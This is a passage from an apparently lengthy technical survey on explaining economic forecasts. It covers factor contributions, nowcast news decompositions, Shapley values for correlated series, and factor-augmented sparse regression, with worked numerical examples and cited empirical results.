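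Comparing these factor names with McCracken and Ng's suggests how far to trust them. Both studies put real activity first and find a price factor, but prices come third in one and second in the other. The eighth factor is about exchange rates in one and about labour and interest rates in the other. The panels overlap heavily, although Pelger and Xiong's has three more years of data and a few different series. A forecaster could reasonably report that a forecast is low because the activity factor is low, but a policymaker would learn very little from hearing that the eighth factor is low.

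### What each series contributes

A factor forecast can be broken down by individual series, although factors are often thought to rule this out. The forecast is linear in the series, so each series has an implied coefficient, and its contribution is that coefficient multiplied by its current standardised value. The contributions add up exactly to the forecast's distance from its average, apart from any part due to the target's own lags.

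Rotating the factors does not change how much each series contributes to the forecast. Replacing A and P with D and S changes both the weights of the series in the factors and the coefficients on the factors, and the two changes cancel. So when a forecast uses several factors, the data determine the contribution of each series but not that of each named factor, which is the opposite of the usual view.

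However, the contributions have a narrower meaning than they seem to. For example, if three standardised activity series all have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the first principal component weights them equally because every pair is equally correlated. Their sum has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8, so dividing it by √7.8 ≈ 2.79 gives a component with variance 1. If the component's coefficient in the forecasting equation is 0.5, each series gets a coefficient of 0.5/2.79 = 0.179. In a month when the readings are −2, −1 and −1.5, the contributions are −0.36, −0.18 and −0.27, and the forecast is 0.81 below average.

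The coefficients are equal because the loadings are equal, and they would be equal even if only the first series led the target. Suppose the target depends on the first series alone, with a coefficient of 0.54. The component is highly correlated with that series, so a long sample would still give the component a coefficient of 0.5 and each series a coefficient of 0.179. But the best forecast for the same month would be −1.08, all of it from the first series. Wang and colleagues are right that the factor forecast can't identify that series. The contributions in the factor forecast show how each series entered the common measure, and only the measure as a whole has an estimated relation to the target.

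The component's weights also depend on how many versions of a series the panel contains. Adding an exact copy of the first series would add no new information, but it would raise that series' share of the total weight from 33 to 52 per cent, counting both copies.

The Chicago Fed publishes contributions to its activity index by category. The index rose from −0.42 in October 2025 to −0.04 in November, according to the January 2026 release (Chicago Fed, 2026).

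| Category | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Production and income | −0.26 | +0.08 |
| Sales, orders and inventories | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Employment, unemployment and hours | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Personal consumption and housing | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Index | −0.42 | −0.04 |

*Contributions to the Chicago Fed National Activity Index. The October figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

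Production accounts for nearly all of the rise. Anyone who forecasts from the index can multiply these numbers by the index's coefficient to get contributions to the forecast. In November, 40 of the 85 series made positive contributions and 45 made negative ones. The Chicago Fed points out that the weights hardly matter when all the series move together but become critical when they conflict. November's result therefore depended on weights that reflect how closely each series has followed the others in the past, not its predictive power.

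### News from each data release

Contributions to the level of a forecast don't explain why it has changed since last week. That question comes up constantly in nowcasting, the estimation of GDP growth for a quarter before the official figure is available. Many nowcasts use a dynamic factor model, which adds an equation for how the factors evolve over time. Such a model predicts each data release before it appears, and the difference between the published number and the prediction is the news:

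change in nowcast = w₁ × (actual₁ − expected₁) + w₂ × (actual₂ − expected₂) + …

Bańbura and Modugno developed this decomposition for models in which data arrive at different times. It works because the news is by construction uncorrelated with everything the model already used, so the new nowcast is the old one plus the best linear prediction from the news. The weight on each series' news depends on how closely that series follows the factors and on which other data are already available. Revisions to earlier data and new coefficient estimates can also change the nowcast, so the forecaster has to account for them separately.

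The three activity series show how news differs from a contribution to the level. Suppose the forecast starts at the average, the readings arrive one at a time, and a single factor explains all the correlation between the series.

| Series | Expected | Actual | News | Change in forecast | Contribution to level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.93 | −0.36 |
| Second | −1.6 | −1 | +0.6 | +0.16 | −0.18 |
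| Third | −1.33 | −1.5 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.27 |
| Total | | | | −0.81 | −0.81 |

*The forecast after all three releases is the same as in the earlier example. The changes do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

The second reading is below average, but it raises the forecast because the model's prediction, based on the first reading, was even lower. A commentator could correctly say both that this series is holding the forecast down and that it raised the forecast this week.

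How much of a forecast revision is credited to each series depends on the order of publication. If the second series had come out first, it would have lowered the forecast by 0.47, and the first series would then have lowered it by only 0.31 instead of 0.93. Early releases tend to get more credit because later ones partly repeat them. Business surveys may therefore look important in a news decomposition simply because they come out before the official data.

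The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing the Staff Nowcast, which is based on a dynamic factor model, in April 2016. It suspended publication in September 2021 because the extreme data of the pandemic made the model difficult to estimate (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023, *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*). The bank relaunched the nowcast two years later, with weekly updates that show the impact of new data releases (New York Fed, 2023).

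In September 2025, the New York Fed's nowcast of third-quarter GDP growth rose from 2.08 to 2.10 per cent. According to investingLive's *New York Fed GDP Nowcast edges higher to 2.1%* (2025), manufacturing surveys from the Philadelphia and New York Feds had larger effects that roughly cancelled each other out, and retail sales added slightly.

A cut in August 2021, a few weeks before the suspension, was larger. investingLive's *NY Fed Nowcast estimate for 3Q growth lowered to 3.5% from 3.8%* (2021) attributed −0.39 percentage points to retail sales, −0.14 to the New York survey and −0.11 to housing starts. These add up to −0.64, but the nowcast fell by only 0.3 points, so other changes must have offset about half of that total. Industrial production, capacity utilisation and building permits were among the positive contributors.

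The same week's data can also affect two quarters differently, so a forecaster cannot always summarise them by saying that activity is strengthening or weakening. In March 2019, news lowered the first-quarter nowcast by 0.1 points and raised the second-quarter nowcast by 0.2 (Sengezer 2019, *NY Fed*). Higher-than-expected inventories explained most of the fall, and a strong Philadelphia survey explained most of the rise.

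These decompositions show the contributions of individual series, but in this kind of model a release changes the GDP nowcast mainly by changing the estimate of the factors. The −0.39 points for retail sales in August 2021 therefore measure how much the surprise in retail sales lowered the model's estimate of growth in the economy as a whole, not how much weaker shopping would subtract from GDP.

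## What the contributions of individual variables show

Wang and colleagues expect variable selection to show how much each series affects a forecast. In a linear model, whether lasso, ridge or a factor regression, that effect is the series' coefficient times the series' distance from its average.

That calculation doesn't work for tree ensembles or neural networks, where the effect of one series can depend on the values of the others. For those models, economists mostly use Shapley values.

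### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way to share the winnings of a team among its players. In a forecast, the players are the series, and they share the gap between the forecast and a baseline. Let v(S) be the model's forecast when it can use only the series in a set S. With n series, the Shapley value of series j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of series in it. The weight in the first bracket is the chance that exactly the series in S come before j in a random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the forecast when j joins the series that came before it. A nowcast credits series in their order of publication, whereas the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

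Suppose a small tree predicts production growth of −1 per cent when building permits are falling and the spread between long and short interest rates is negative, and 3 per cent otherwise. Permits fall in half of all months, the spread is negative in a fifth of all months, and the two events are independent. Without information on either series, the average forecast is 2.6 per cent. It is 2.2 per cent given only that permits are falling, and 1 per cent given only that the spread is negative.

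| Series that comes first | Credit to permits | Credit to the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | −0.4 | −3.2 |
| Spread | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.2 | −2.4 |

*Shares of the fall in the forecast from 2.6 to −1.*

The spread gets twice as much credit because a negative spread is the rarer of the two conditions.

Buckmann and Joseph (2022), in *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, prefer Shapley values to other measures because only Shapley values combine three properties. The values add up to the forecast, a series that never changes the forecast gets zero, and a series that matters more in one model than in another gets a larger value in the first. When a forecast averages several models, as a random forest averages its trees, the Shapley value of a series is the average of its values in those models.

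### Calculating Shapley values

Ten series have 1,024 subsets, which a computer can easily evaluate one by one. The 122 series that Montes-Galdón uses have about 5 × 10³⁶ subsets, too many to evaluate this way.

The values are easier to compute for trees. A tree's forecast depends on which final group the month falls into, and only the series on the path to a group affect whether the month gets there. In a tree with three levels of splits, each path involves at most three series and so at most eight subsets. Agyekum (2026) notes in *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* that an algorithm that uses this structure can compute the values for tree ensembles exactly and efficiently. The calculation is exact given a rule for handling splits on a missing series. A common rule follows both branches and weights them by the number of past months in each.

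For other models, forecasters usually rely on sampling. *Mixing it up* (2024), which breaks down forecasts of inflation risk, repeatedly draws a random set of series and a random earlier month. It computes the forecast once with today's value of the series being assessed and once with the value from the earlier month, then averages the differences. The resulting contributions may not add up exactly to the gap being explained, and the size of the discrepancy shows how accurate the approximation is. The method is accurate if the predictors are independent, but macroeconomic series are not.

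### When two series carry the same information

The formula requires a forecast from a model that lacks some of its inputs. The two main ways to produce one can give very different results when series are correlated.

In the first method, the forecaster keeps today's values of the known series and fills in the others with values from random past months, which removes the correlation between the two groups. In a linear model, adding series j then changes the forecast by j's coefficient times j's distance from its average, regardless of which series were added before it. The Shapley value of j is therefore the same as its ordinary linear contribution.

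The second method keeps the correlation between the series: the forecaster fills in the missing ones with values that are likely given the known ones. If total industrial production is very low, manufacturing production is probably low too, so the forecaster fills in a low value for it.

Suppose two standardised series have a correlation of 0.95, both are at −2, and their coefficients in the best forecast sum to 1. One lasso model keeps only the first series, another keeps only the second, and ridge gives each a coefficient of 0.5. All three models forecast −2.

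| Model | Forecast | Contributions, correlation broken | Contributions, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso with the first series | −2 | −2 and 0 | −1.05 and −0.95 |
| Lasso with the second series | −2 | 0 and −2 | −0.95 and −1.05 |
| Ridge | −2 | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |

The first entry in the last column averages each series' effect on the forecast over the two orders in which the series can become known. The forecast is 0 when neither series is known and −2 when the first is known, with or without the second. When only the second is known, the likely value of the first is 0.95 × −2 = −1.9, so the forecast is −1.9. The first series changes the forecast by −2 if it is known first and by −0.1 if it is known second, an average of −1.05. The second changes it by −1.9 if it is known first and by 0 if it is known second, an average of −0.95.

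The choice of model barely affects the forecast. Over many months, the forecasts of the two lasso models would have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and 0.99 with the ridge forecast. But the contribution can shift entirely from one series to the other. De Mol and colleagues found that the series lasso selected to forecast industrial production changed entirely between two samples, so such a shift could easily happen in practice.

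Keeping the correlation makes the contributions more stable, but it can also assign a contribution to a series the model doesn't use. In the first lasso model, a series with a coefficient of zero has a contribution of −0.95. If the statistical agency corrected an error in that series, the forecast wouldn't change. A forecaster who wants to check a model for mistakes needs contributions that break the correlation, because they describe what the model does with its inputs. Contributions that keep the correlation come closer to describing what information the inputs hold, so they may be better for someone who asks which data pointed to weak growth.

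Breaking the correlation causes a further problem in nonlinear models. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that filling in series this way can create unrealistic combinations. In the example, when the first series is at −2, the second should be close to −1.9, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Even its average value, 0, is six standard deviations away. A neural network's training data contains no such month, so its forecast there is close to arbitrary, but the calculation still includes that forecast.

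Keeping the correlation between series requires estimating how each one behaves given any set of the others. With 130 series and a few hundred months, this is the same kind of estimation problem that regularisation was meant to solve. The estimation is also slow. *shapr* (2025), a software package for this kind of Shapley value, describes modelling these conditional distributions as the computationally intensive part, and includes a function that reuses the work when explaining forecasts for several horizons.

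Pretrained time-series models offer a third way because they accept any set of inputs. The paper on calendar features withholds a group of inputs and has the model forecast from the rest.

### Groups of series

The simplest remedy is to treat similar series as one player. In the example, the pair's contribution is −2 in all three models, however the forecaster handles the correlation. The forecaster can no longer say what each series contributed, but the data did not support that claim anyway.

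Shapley values can be computed exactly even for a neural network if the indicators are sorted into a few groups. Montes-Galdón uses nine groups, which have only 512 subsets, so the network can be run on every one. When a group is left out, its indicators are set to their sample medians. The network produces a number for each month, and trend inflation is a weighted average of these numbers over time. Applying the same weights to the monthly Shapley values gives each group's contribution to the trend.

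Montes-Galdón estimates two trends. The current trend is the part of today's inflation that persists, and the forward-looking trend is the best predictor of inflation in the coming twelve months. The paper uses two kinds of network. The encoder uses only each month's indicators, while the attention network uses a weighted average of the current and past months, with more weight on recent months and on those with similar conditions.

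| Group | Encoder | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Prices | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Housing | −0.37 | −0.41 |
| Other | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Total rise | 4.91 | 5.56 |

*Contributions to the rise in forward-looking trend inflation from January 2019 to its peak in March 2021, in percentage points, from Montes-Galdón. The totals include a small change that occurs with all indicators at their medians.*

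The encoder's contributions suggest that the recovery in activity and jobs raised the trend, while the attention network's suggest that monetary expansion did. A central bank might respond quite differently to these two explanations. Money and credit surged in the spring of 2020, well before inflation rose. The explanations differ because the encoder registers this surge only in the months when it happened, while the attention network keeps it among its inputs for several months. When Montes-Galdón removed past months of money and credit from the attention network's average, the contribution of these variables fell from 2.78 to 1.31 points.

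Neither network forecast inflation significantly better than the other after the pandemic, so a forecaster can't use accuracy to decide which network's explanation is right. Montes-Galdón treats the difference between the explanations as uncertainty about the model. But employment was the largest contributor to the current trend in both networks, which makes that result more credible.

Other choices mattered less, except for assuming that the volatility of inflation is constant, which raised the encoder's contribution from money and credit from 0.66 to 1.76 points. Measuring contributions from the averages of 2010–2019 instead of the medians changed none of them by more than 0.52 points.

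The group values also don't show interactions between groups separately. Employment and money both pointed to higher inflation in 2020 and 2021, but their joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value divides this difference between the two groups. Across the groups in the encoder, interactions accounted for 11 to 30 per cent of the size of the contributions.

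Grouping variables doesn't remove correlation between the groups. In the 2010s, housing lowered the estimated trends by 4.9 to 8.5 points while the other groups together raised them by about as much, and the trends changed by less than 2 points. These contributions could reflect real forces that happened to cancel out. But a model can also estimate large effects of opposite sign for collinear predictors, so the pattern is a reason for caution.

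*Blockwise boosted inflation*, a Bank of England paper, instead builds economic structure into the model before estimating it.

### UK inflation from hundreds of prices

Grouped contributions can also help explain why a model forecasts badly. *Forecasting UK inflation bottom up* (Joseph, Potjagailo and colleagues, 2024) forecasts consumer price inflation from the prices of individual items over a twenty-year sample. The study began with 581 item series and 43 macroeconomic series, according to Central Banking's *‘Bottom-up’ approach can improve inflation forecasts*. Twenty years of monthly data give 240 observations, so there were more than twice as many items as observations.

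An autoregression was hard to beat overall. Ridge regression on the item series forecast headline inflation well, and several shrinkage methods did significantly better than the benchmark when inflation was rising, falling, or unusually high or low. Adding macroeconomic series to the items helped little. Nonlinear machine-learning methods, including the random forest, performed relatively poorly.

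Joseph and colleagues then used Shapley values to see which groups of indicators the random forest used. A linear model applies the same coefficients every month, but a forest can rely on different groups in different months. They conclude that this flexibility may have made the forecasts more variable and so less accurate. This is plausible, since each switch is based on the few past months with similar conditions. However, although the Shapley values show that the forest switched between groups, they do not show how accurate it would have been if it had not.

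The published version is more cautious than the earlier drafts. The 2021 working paper found machine-learning methods more useful than other methods at short horizons when inflation was rising, as long as they used both items and macroeconomic indicators. It also reported a substantial gain from ridge at the six-month horizon, but little gain from other models or at other horizons.

The gains in particular periods are hard to use, because a forecaster learns only afterwards that inflation was rising throughout the period being forecast, and so can't switch to a shrinkage method in time. The results still suggest that ridge is a reasonable default for headline inflation, because it uses many items without changing their weights from month to month.

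### Testing whether a contribution is useful

A series can make large contributions to a forecast without helping to predict anything. Buckmann and Joseph propose a workflow with three steps:

1. Compare the forecasting accuracy of machine-learning models with that of simpler ones, to see whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.
2. Break each forecast down into Shapley values.
3. Regress the actual outcome on the Shapley values from the test period, and check whether each series has a significantly positive coefficient.

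The third step is

y(t) = a + β₁φ₁(t) + β₂φ₂(t) + … + β_n φ_n(t) + e(t)

where φ_i(t) is the contribution of series i to the forecast for date t. The contributions already include the direction of each effect, so a useful series should have a positive β whether it raises or lowers the target. If every β equals 1, the contributions are the right size on average. A β of zero or less means that the series moved the forecast but gave no help in predicting the outcome.

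One number summarises the results for each series. It is the series' average share of the absolute contributions, with a sign for the direction of the effect and a marker for statistical significance. In a linear model this number corresponds to the ordinary coefficient. In a nonlinear model the effect of a one-unit change varies with conditions, so the number doesn't measure it, and the significance test is valid only for the range of conditions in the test period.

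Buckmann and Joseph used the workflow to forecast the year-on-year change in US unemployment one year ahead for 1990–2019. They chose ten predictors from FRED-MD: past changes in unemployment, the three-month Treasury bill rate, personal income, industrial production, consumption, share prices, business loans, consumer prices, oil prices and the money stock. Gradient boosting and neural networks outperformed linear models, which Buckmann and Joseph attribute to nonlinear and changing relationships.

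They also tried larger sets of predictors, but the 2023 journal version concludes that a small set chosen by experts best balances accuracy and interpretability. A small set also makes the test more reliable. In the two-series example, the ridge contributions have a correlation of 0.95, just like the series themselves, so their βs are just as hard to estimate separately. If lasso drops the second series, its contribution is always zero and there is nothing to test. With over a hundred series, the third step would bring back the original estimation problem.

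Choosing one series for each part of the economy largely avoids this, but changes what the result means. If industrial production is the only measure of output in the model, a significant contribution from it is evidence that output matters, but not that industrial production matters more than another measure of output would have.

The contributions can also show the shape of a relationship. Plotting the Shapley values for unemployment against the unemployment rate, for example, shows whether unemployment matters only above some level. Agyekum did this with boosted trees for Canadian inflation from 2012 to 2026. Past inflation contributed more than unemployment. Higher unemployment lowered the forecast only slightly between about 5 and 8 per cent, but much more strongly above 10 per cent. Unemployment was that high only during the pandemic in 2020, so this part of the curve is based on a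 few exceptional months.

### Crediting accuracy instead of the forecast

In *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) apply the Shapley formula but replace the forecast v(S) with its loss, such as the squared error, on data not used to fit the model. The resulting values add up to the model's total out-of-sample loss. The method works with any model and any measure of loss.

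Suppose two series each contribute −1 to a forecast of −2, measured from an average of 0.

| Outcome | Squared error using neither | Using one | Using both | Change credited to each series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | +4 |

*Negative numbers in the last column mean that the series reduced the error.*

The contributions to the forecast are the same in every row, but using the two series makes the forecast more accurate in the first row, leaves its accuracy unchanged in the second and makes it less accurate in the third. In the second row, either series alone would have given a perfect forecast, and using both makes the forecast overshoot.

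Borup and colleagues also average the usual Shapley importance over all the models estimated during the test, using each model's training data. They then compare the two rankings with a score they call model accordance. If a series ranks high in training but does little to reduce out-of-sample errors, the model may have relied on a pattern that was noise or later disappeared. *TempShap* (2026) also applies Shapley values to the loss, but further divides the loss by date and forecast horizon.

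Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, use a similar approach for groups of variables. They forecast UK inflation with boosted trees from summaries of the millions of individual prices behind the consumer price index, and combine this forecast with one from macroeconomic series and one from past inflation alone. To measure the value of each group of price data, they re-estimate the model for every subset of groups and record how much the group reduces the median absolute error of the combined forecast.

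| Group of price data | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prices that did not change | −7.0 | 36.4 |
| Average size of price changes | −14.9 | 5.7 |
| Other features of price changes | −19.1 | 19.8 |
| Time since the last change | 2.9 | −21.1 |
| Total | −38.1 | 40.8 |

*Percentage reduction in error credited to each group, added up over forecasts 1 to 24 months ahead, from Chen and colleagues. Negative numbers mean that the group made forecasts worse. The totals are calculated from their figures.*

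The numbers look large because they are sums over 24 horizons. On average, the price data reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent per horizon after 2020, and increased it by 1.6 per cent before then. The share of unchanged prices accounts for most of the gain after 2020, which fits the idea that firms change prices more often after large shocks. But the groups' values are based on five years of data dominated by one surge in inflation, so they may not hold in the next surge.

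Re-estimating the model for each subset of variables avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs. It also measures how much accuracy a forecaster would lose without a group of variables, rather than how much a given model relied on that group. This is often more useful for deciding which data to collect, but re-estimation takes far more computing time when there are many groups.

### Explanations in real time

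In models that use revised data, some of the credit can go to information that nobody had when the forecast was due. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, estimated the same models for US inflation twice, once with the data first available at each date and once with today's revised data. Their nine predictors included two measures of inflation, the consumer price index (CPI) and the Federal Reserve's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE).

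They calculated Shapley values for a random forest that forecast three months ahead. They explained each date's forecast using the model as estimated at that date, rather than one model fitted to the whole sample.

| Predictor | Real-time data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.834 | 0.223 |
| Payroll growth | 0.332 | 0.214 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.107 | 0.072 |
| GDP growth | 0.059 | 0.117 |
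| PCE inflation | 0.039 | 0.778 |

*Average absolute Shapley value, in percentage points of inflation, from Agyekum and Obese. The other four predictors had values below 0.08 with both kinds of data.*

PCE inflation was nearly irrelevant with real-time data and the most important predictor with revised data, but the forest's root mean squared error fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The combined importance of the two inflation measures rose only from about 0.87 to 1.00, while the split between them reversed. This is much like the example with two correlated series.

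Agyekum and Obese suggest that the forest did not rely on PCE inflation in real time because its first releases were unreliable. But they report revisions to annual PCE inflation with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points and a maximum of 11.1, although PCE inflation stayed roughly between −1 and 7 per cent over the period. Genuine revisions can't be that large. A likely cause is that the statistical agency periodically changes the base year of the index. Dividing a first release on the new base by one on the old base gives a false growth rate. The CPI kept the same base throughout and shows almost no revisions. If the real-time predictors contain the same error, not relying on PCE inflation was right for the forest, but a forecaster at the time would have had better data.

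The comparison between training data and new forecasts doesn't depend on this explanation for revised data. With revised data, the importance of payroll growth was 0.600 when one forest was fitted and explained on the whole sample, but 0.214 when each forecast was explained with the model available at the time. An explanation based on the whole sample could therefore greatly overstate how much the actual forecasts relied on payrolls. The forest was also less accurate than a forecast that inflation would stay the same, which had an error of 0.81. Its Shapley values describe what a rather poor model relied on and are weak evidence about what predicts inflation.

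An explanation can change when a forecaster re-estimates the model, even if the data are not revised. Montes-Galdón re-estimated the inflation model each month from December 2020 to November 2023, always using the September 2026 version of the data. In the estimates using data up to June 2022, employment had raised the forward-looking trend since January 2019 by 5.6 points in the encoder and 5.0 in the attention network. In the estimates using data up to December 2025, its contribution over the same period was 1.7 points in the encoder and −0.3 in the attention network.

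The trend had also changed. Near the end of a sample, the forward-looking trend is partly a forecast, and in June 2022 it stood at 10.7 per cent in both networks. Inflation then fell, and later estimates put the trend far lower. The large contribution from employment accurately showed what the model was using in June 2022, but much of it explained a rise in trend inflation that later estimates from the same model removed.

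## Models that combine aggregate meaning with variable-level detail

A factor forecast leaves out movements confined to a single series. Lasso can pick these up, but it can represent the general state of the economy only through the series it selects. Several recent models capture both the general state of the economy and movements in single series. Some estimate factors first and then add a few series that contribute further predictive information. In others, the forecaster sorts the series into economic groups in advance, and the forecast is the sum of the groups' contributions.

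### Factors plus a few series

The factor-augmented sparse regression of Fan, Lou and Yu keeps the usual factor model for the panel but adds the idiosyncratic components e_i to the equation for the target:

y = γ₁F₁ + … + γ_r F_r + β₁e₁ + … + β_k e_k + ε

Most of the βs are zero. The estimation has four steps:

1. Estimate the factors by principal components.
2. Subtract from each series the part that the factors explain, which leaves its idiosyncratic component.
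3. Regress the target on the factors by least squares, without a penalty.
4. Use lasso to regress what remains of the target on the idiosyncratic components.

Doing steps 3 and 4 separately gives the same answer as doing them together, because the estimated factors are uncorrelated in the sample with the estimated idiosyncratic components.

If every β is zero, the model is a factor regression. To see how it also includes sparse regression, replace each e_i with x_i minus its common part. With one factor and loadings λ_i, the equation becomes

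y = (γ − Σ β_i λ_i) F + β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k + ε

When the term in brackets is zero, only the original series remain. Lasso on the original series therefore assumes that the factor affects the target only through the series in the equation. Suppose building permits are the only series with a nonzero coefficient. If their loading on the factor is 0.8 and their coefficient is 0.5, the factor's effect must be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, whereas the combined model can estimate any value for that effect.

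Removing the common part also makes selection easier. If one factor accounts for 65 per cent of the variance of every series and the idiosyncratic components are independent, any two series with loadings of the same sign have a correlation of 0.65, which falls to zero once the forecaster subtracts the factor. Lasso is then less likely to choose a broad aggregate in place of the narrower series that matter. Fan, Lou and Yu prove that their estimates of β approach the true values even without the irrepresentable condition that lasso needs to find the right series. Selecting exactly the right series still requires a stronger condition of that kind, but it applies only to the idiosyncratic components.

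Some correlation can remain after the factors are removed. Fan, Masini and Medeiros (2021), in *Bridging Factor and Sparse Models*, removed 16 known factors and two estimated ones from the monthly returns of 9,456 US firms. Returns within some sectors, such as utilities and mining, were still correlated. In a macroeconomic panel, alternative measures of the money stock would probably also remain correlated, so lasso's choice among them would stay close to arbitrary.

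### Reading the result

The forecast combines an aggregate part with contributions from a few series that carry information of their own. Suppose a single activity factor stands at −2 and permits at −1.2, in standardised units. With a loading of 0.8, permits should be at −1.6 in an economy this weak, so their idiosyncratic component is +0.4. If the target has a coefficient of 0.8 on the factor and 0.5 on this component, the forecaster can present the forecast in two ways.

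| Form of the equation | Contribution of the factor | Contribution of permits | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor and idiosyncratic component | −1.6 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| Factor and original series | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

*Contributions measured from an average of 0. Both rows use the same estimated model.*

Permits raise the forecast in one row and lower it in the other. The first row separates what permits add from what the factor already captures, which is the reason for using this model. But the forecaster then has to explain that permits are low but higher than the rest of the economy would suggest, and that this difference raises the forecast. That is much harder to say than "permits are falling". Agencies also don't publish the idiosyncratic component, and its past values change whenever the forecaster re-estimates the factors.

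The interpretation also depends on how many factors the forecaster keeps. If there are too few, the missing factor ends up in the idiosyncratic component of every series it affects. In the earlier example of a missed housing factor, lasso might select one of the ten housing series, and the forecaster would mistake a movement in housing as a whole for news about that series.

### Whether factors or selected series are enough alone

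The combined model contains both simpler models, so a forecaster can use it to test them. To test whether factors suffice, Fan, Lou and Yu correct the lasso coefficients for shrinkage towards zero and take the largest. They then simulate how large it would be by chance if every β were zero.

The test of whether sparse regression suffices uses one part of the sample, about a third in the simulations, to select series. It uses the rest to check whether adding the factors to those series reduces the squared error by more than chance would. Using the same months for both steps would make the test reject sparse regression too often.

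They applied both tests to two FRED-MD series, housing starts in the Northeast and the five-year Treasury yield. They also predicted each series from the others, re-estimating the models on the previous 90 months.

| Target and period | R², both parts | R², sparse only | R², factors only | p-value, factors suffice | p-value, sparse suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing starts, 1992–2007 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.002 | 0.575 |
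| Treasury yield, 1992–2007 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Housing starts, 2010–2020 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.22 | about 0 | 0.020 |
| Treasury yield, 2010–2020 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.017 | 0.029 |

*From Fan, Lou and Yu. R² is the reduction in squared error out of sample, relative to the average of the previous 90 months. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the simpler model.*

The tests reject factors alone in all four cases and sparse regression alone in three. However, the model pairs each target with the other series from the same month, so these are not forecasts. The panel includes total housing starts, which include those in the Northeast, and Treasury yields at other maturities. A regression that can use series so closely related to the target has an advantage over one that has only the factors. The R² values for the later period are also based on only 25 months.

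Beyhum and Striaukas (2024), in *Testing for sparse idiosyncratic components in factor-augmented regression models*, tested whether factors suffice for forecasting one month ahead. If they do, the part of the target that the factors leave unexplained should be uncorrelated with every idiosyncratic component. The test compares the largest of the estimated covariances with simulated values. Their theory covers data correlated over time, whereas Fan, Lou and Yu proved their own test valid only for independent observations without heavy tails.

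| Group of FRED-MD series | Series | Rejections at 5% | Rejections at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Labour market | 31 | 21 | 13 |
| Housing | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Money and credit | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Prices | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| Stock market | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 120 | 64 | 36 |

*Series for which the test rejects factors alone, 1980–2019. Calculated from the shares that Beyhum and Striaukas report.*

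Chance alone would produce about six rejections at the 5 per cent level. The housing result is surprising because Fan, Lou and Yu rejected the hypothesis that factors alone were adequate for housing starts in both periods. The most likely reason is that total starts help a lot in estimating the same month's starts in one region but add little to a forecast of the next month's.

The 64 rejections may overstate the case for adding individual series, because the equation for each target leaves out the target's own lags. Manufacturing production could therefore help to forecast total industrial production only as a proxy for last month's total. Adding lags of the target would show how many of the rejections remain. In simulations, the test also rejected too often when the model had too few factors.

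The test detects a few relevant series well but many weak ones poorly. In a simulation with 200 series and 200 periods, it rejected the hypothesis that factors alone are enough 97 per cent of the time when one idiosyncratic component carried all the extra signal. When the same amount of signal was spread over all 200, the rejection rate was only 7 per cent. A failure to reject, as for housing, therefore doesn't show that factors are enough.

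These results are compatible with those of Giannone and colleagues, who asked whether a few series could replace the whole panel, because a few series can add to the factors even if they can't replace them.

### What the combination adds to accuracy

FarmPredict, the forecasting method of Fan, Masini and Medeiros, predicts the factors from their own past. It predicts the target's idiosyncratic component from the past idiosyncratic components of all the series. The forecast is the sum of the two parts. For industrial production, a forecaster could say how much of the expected growth reflects the economy in general and how much is particular to industry.

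The combined model forecasts monthly growth in industrial production one month ahead from 122 FRED-MD series, using one factor and 24 lags. Lasso therefore has to select from 2,928 idiosyncratic terms with only 480 months of data. The model's mean squared error was 0.908 times that of an autoregression. The ratio was 0.922 for lasso on the original series, 1.025 for a factor regression without lags of industrial production, and 0.922 for a factor regression with them.

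FarmPredict's lead over its closest rivals is about 1.5 per cent. The paper dates the first forecast to January 1990, but a 480-month window that begins in January 1960 allows forecasts only from 2000, which gives about 240. If the errors of two methods have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference between them would be 4 per cent, so chance could easily explain the lead.

Using only one factor also put the factor regression at a disadvantage, because most of the gain for industrial production in Stock and Watson's test came from the second factor. Some of the signal that FarmPredict extracted from the idiosyncratic components may have been this second factor.

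The clearest gain is in nowcasting. Beyhum and Striaukas (2024), in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting*, predicted the first official estimate of US GDP growth from 76 monthly macroeconomic series and 36 weekly financial ones. By the end of a quarter, the model uses 26 values of each weekly series and six of each monthly series. Giving each value its own coefficient would require 1,392 of them, but the first estimation sample had only 96 quarters.

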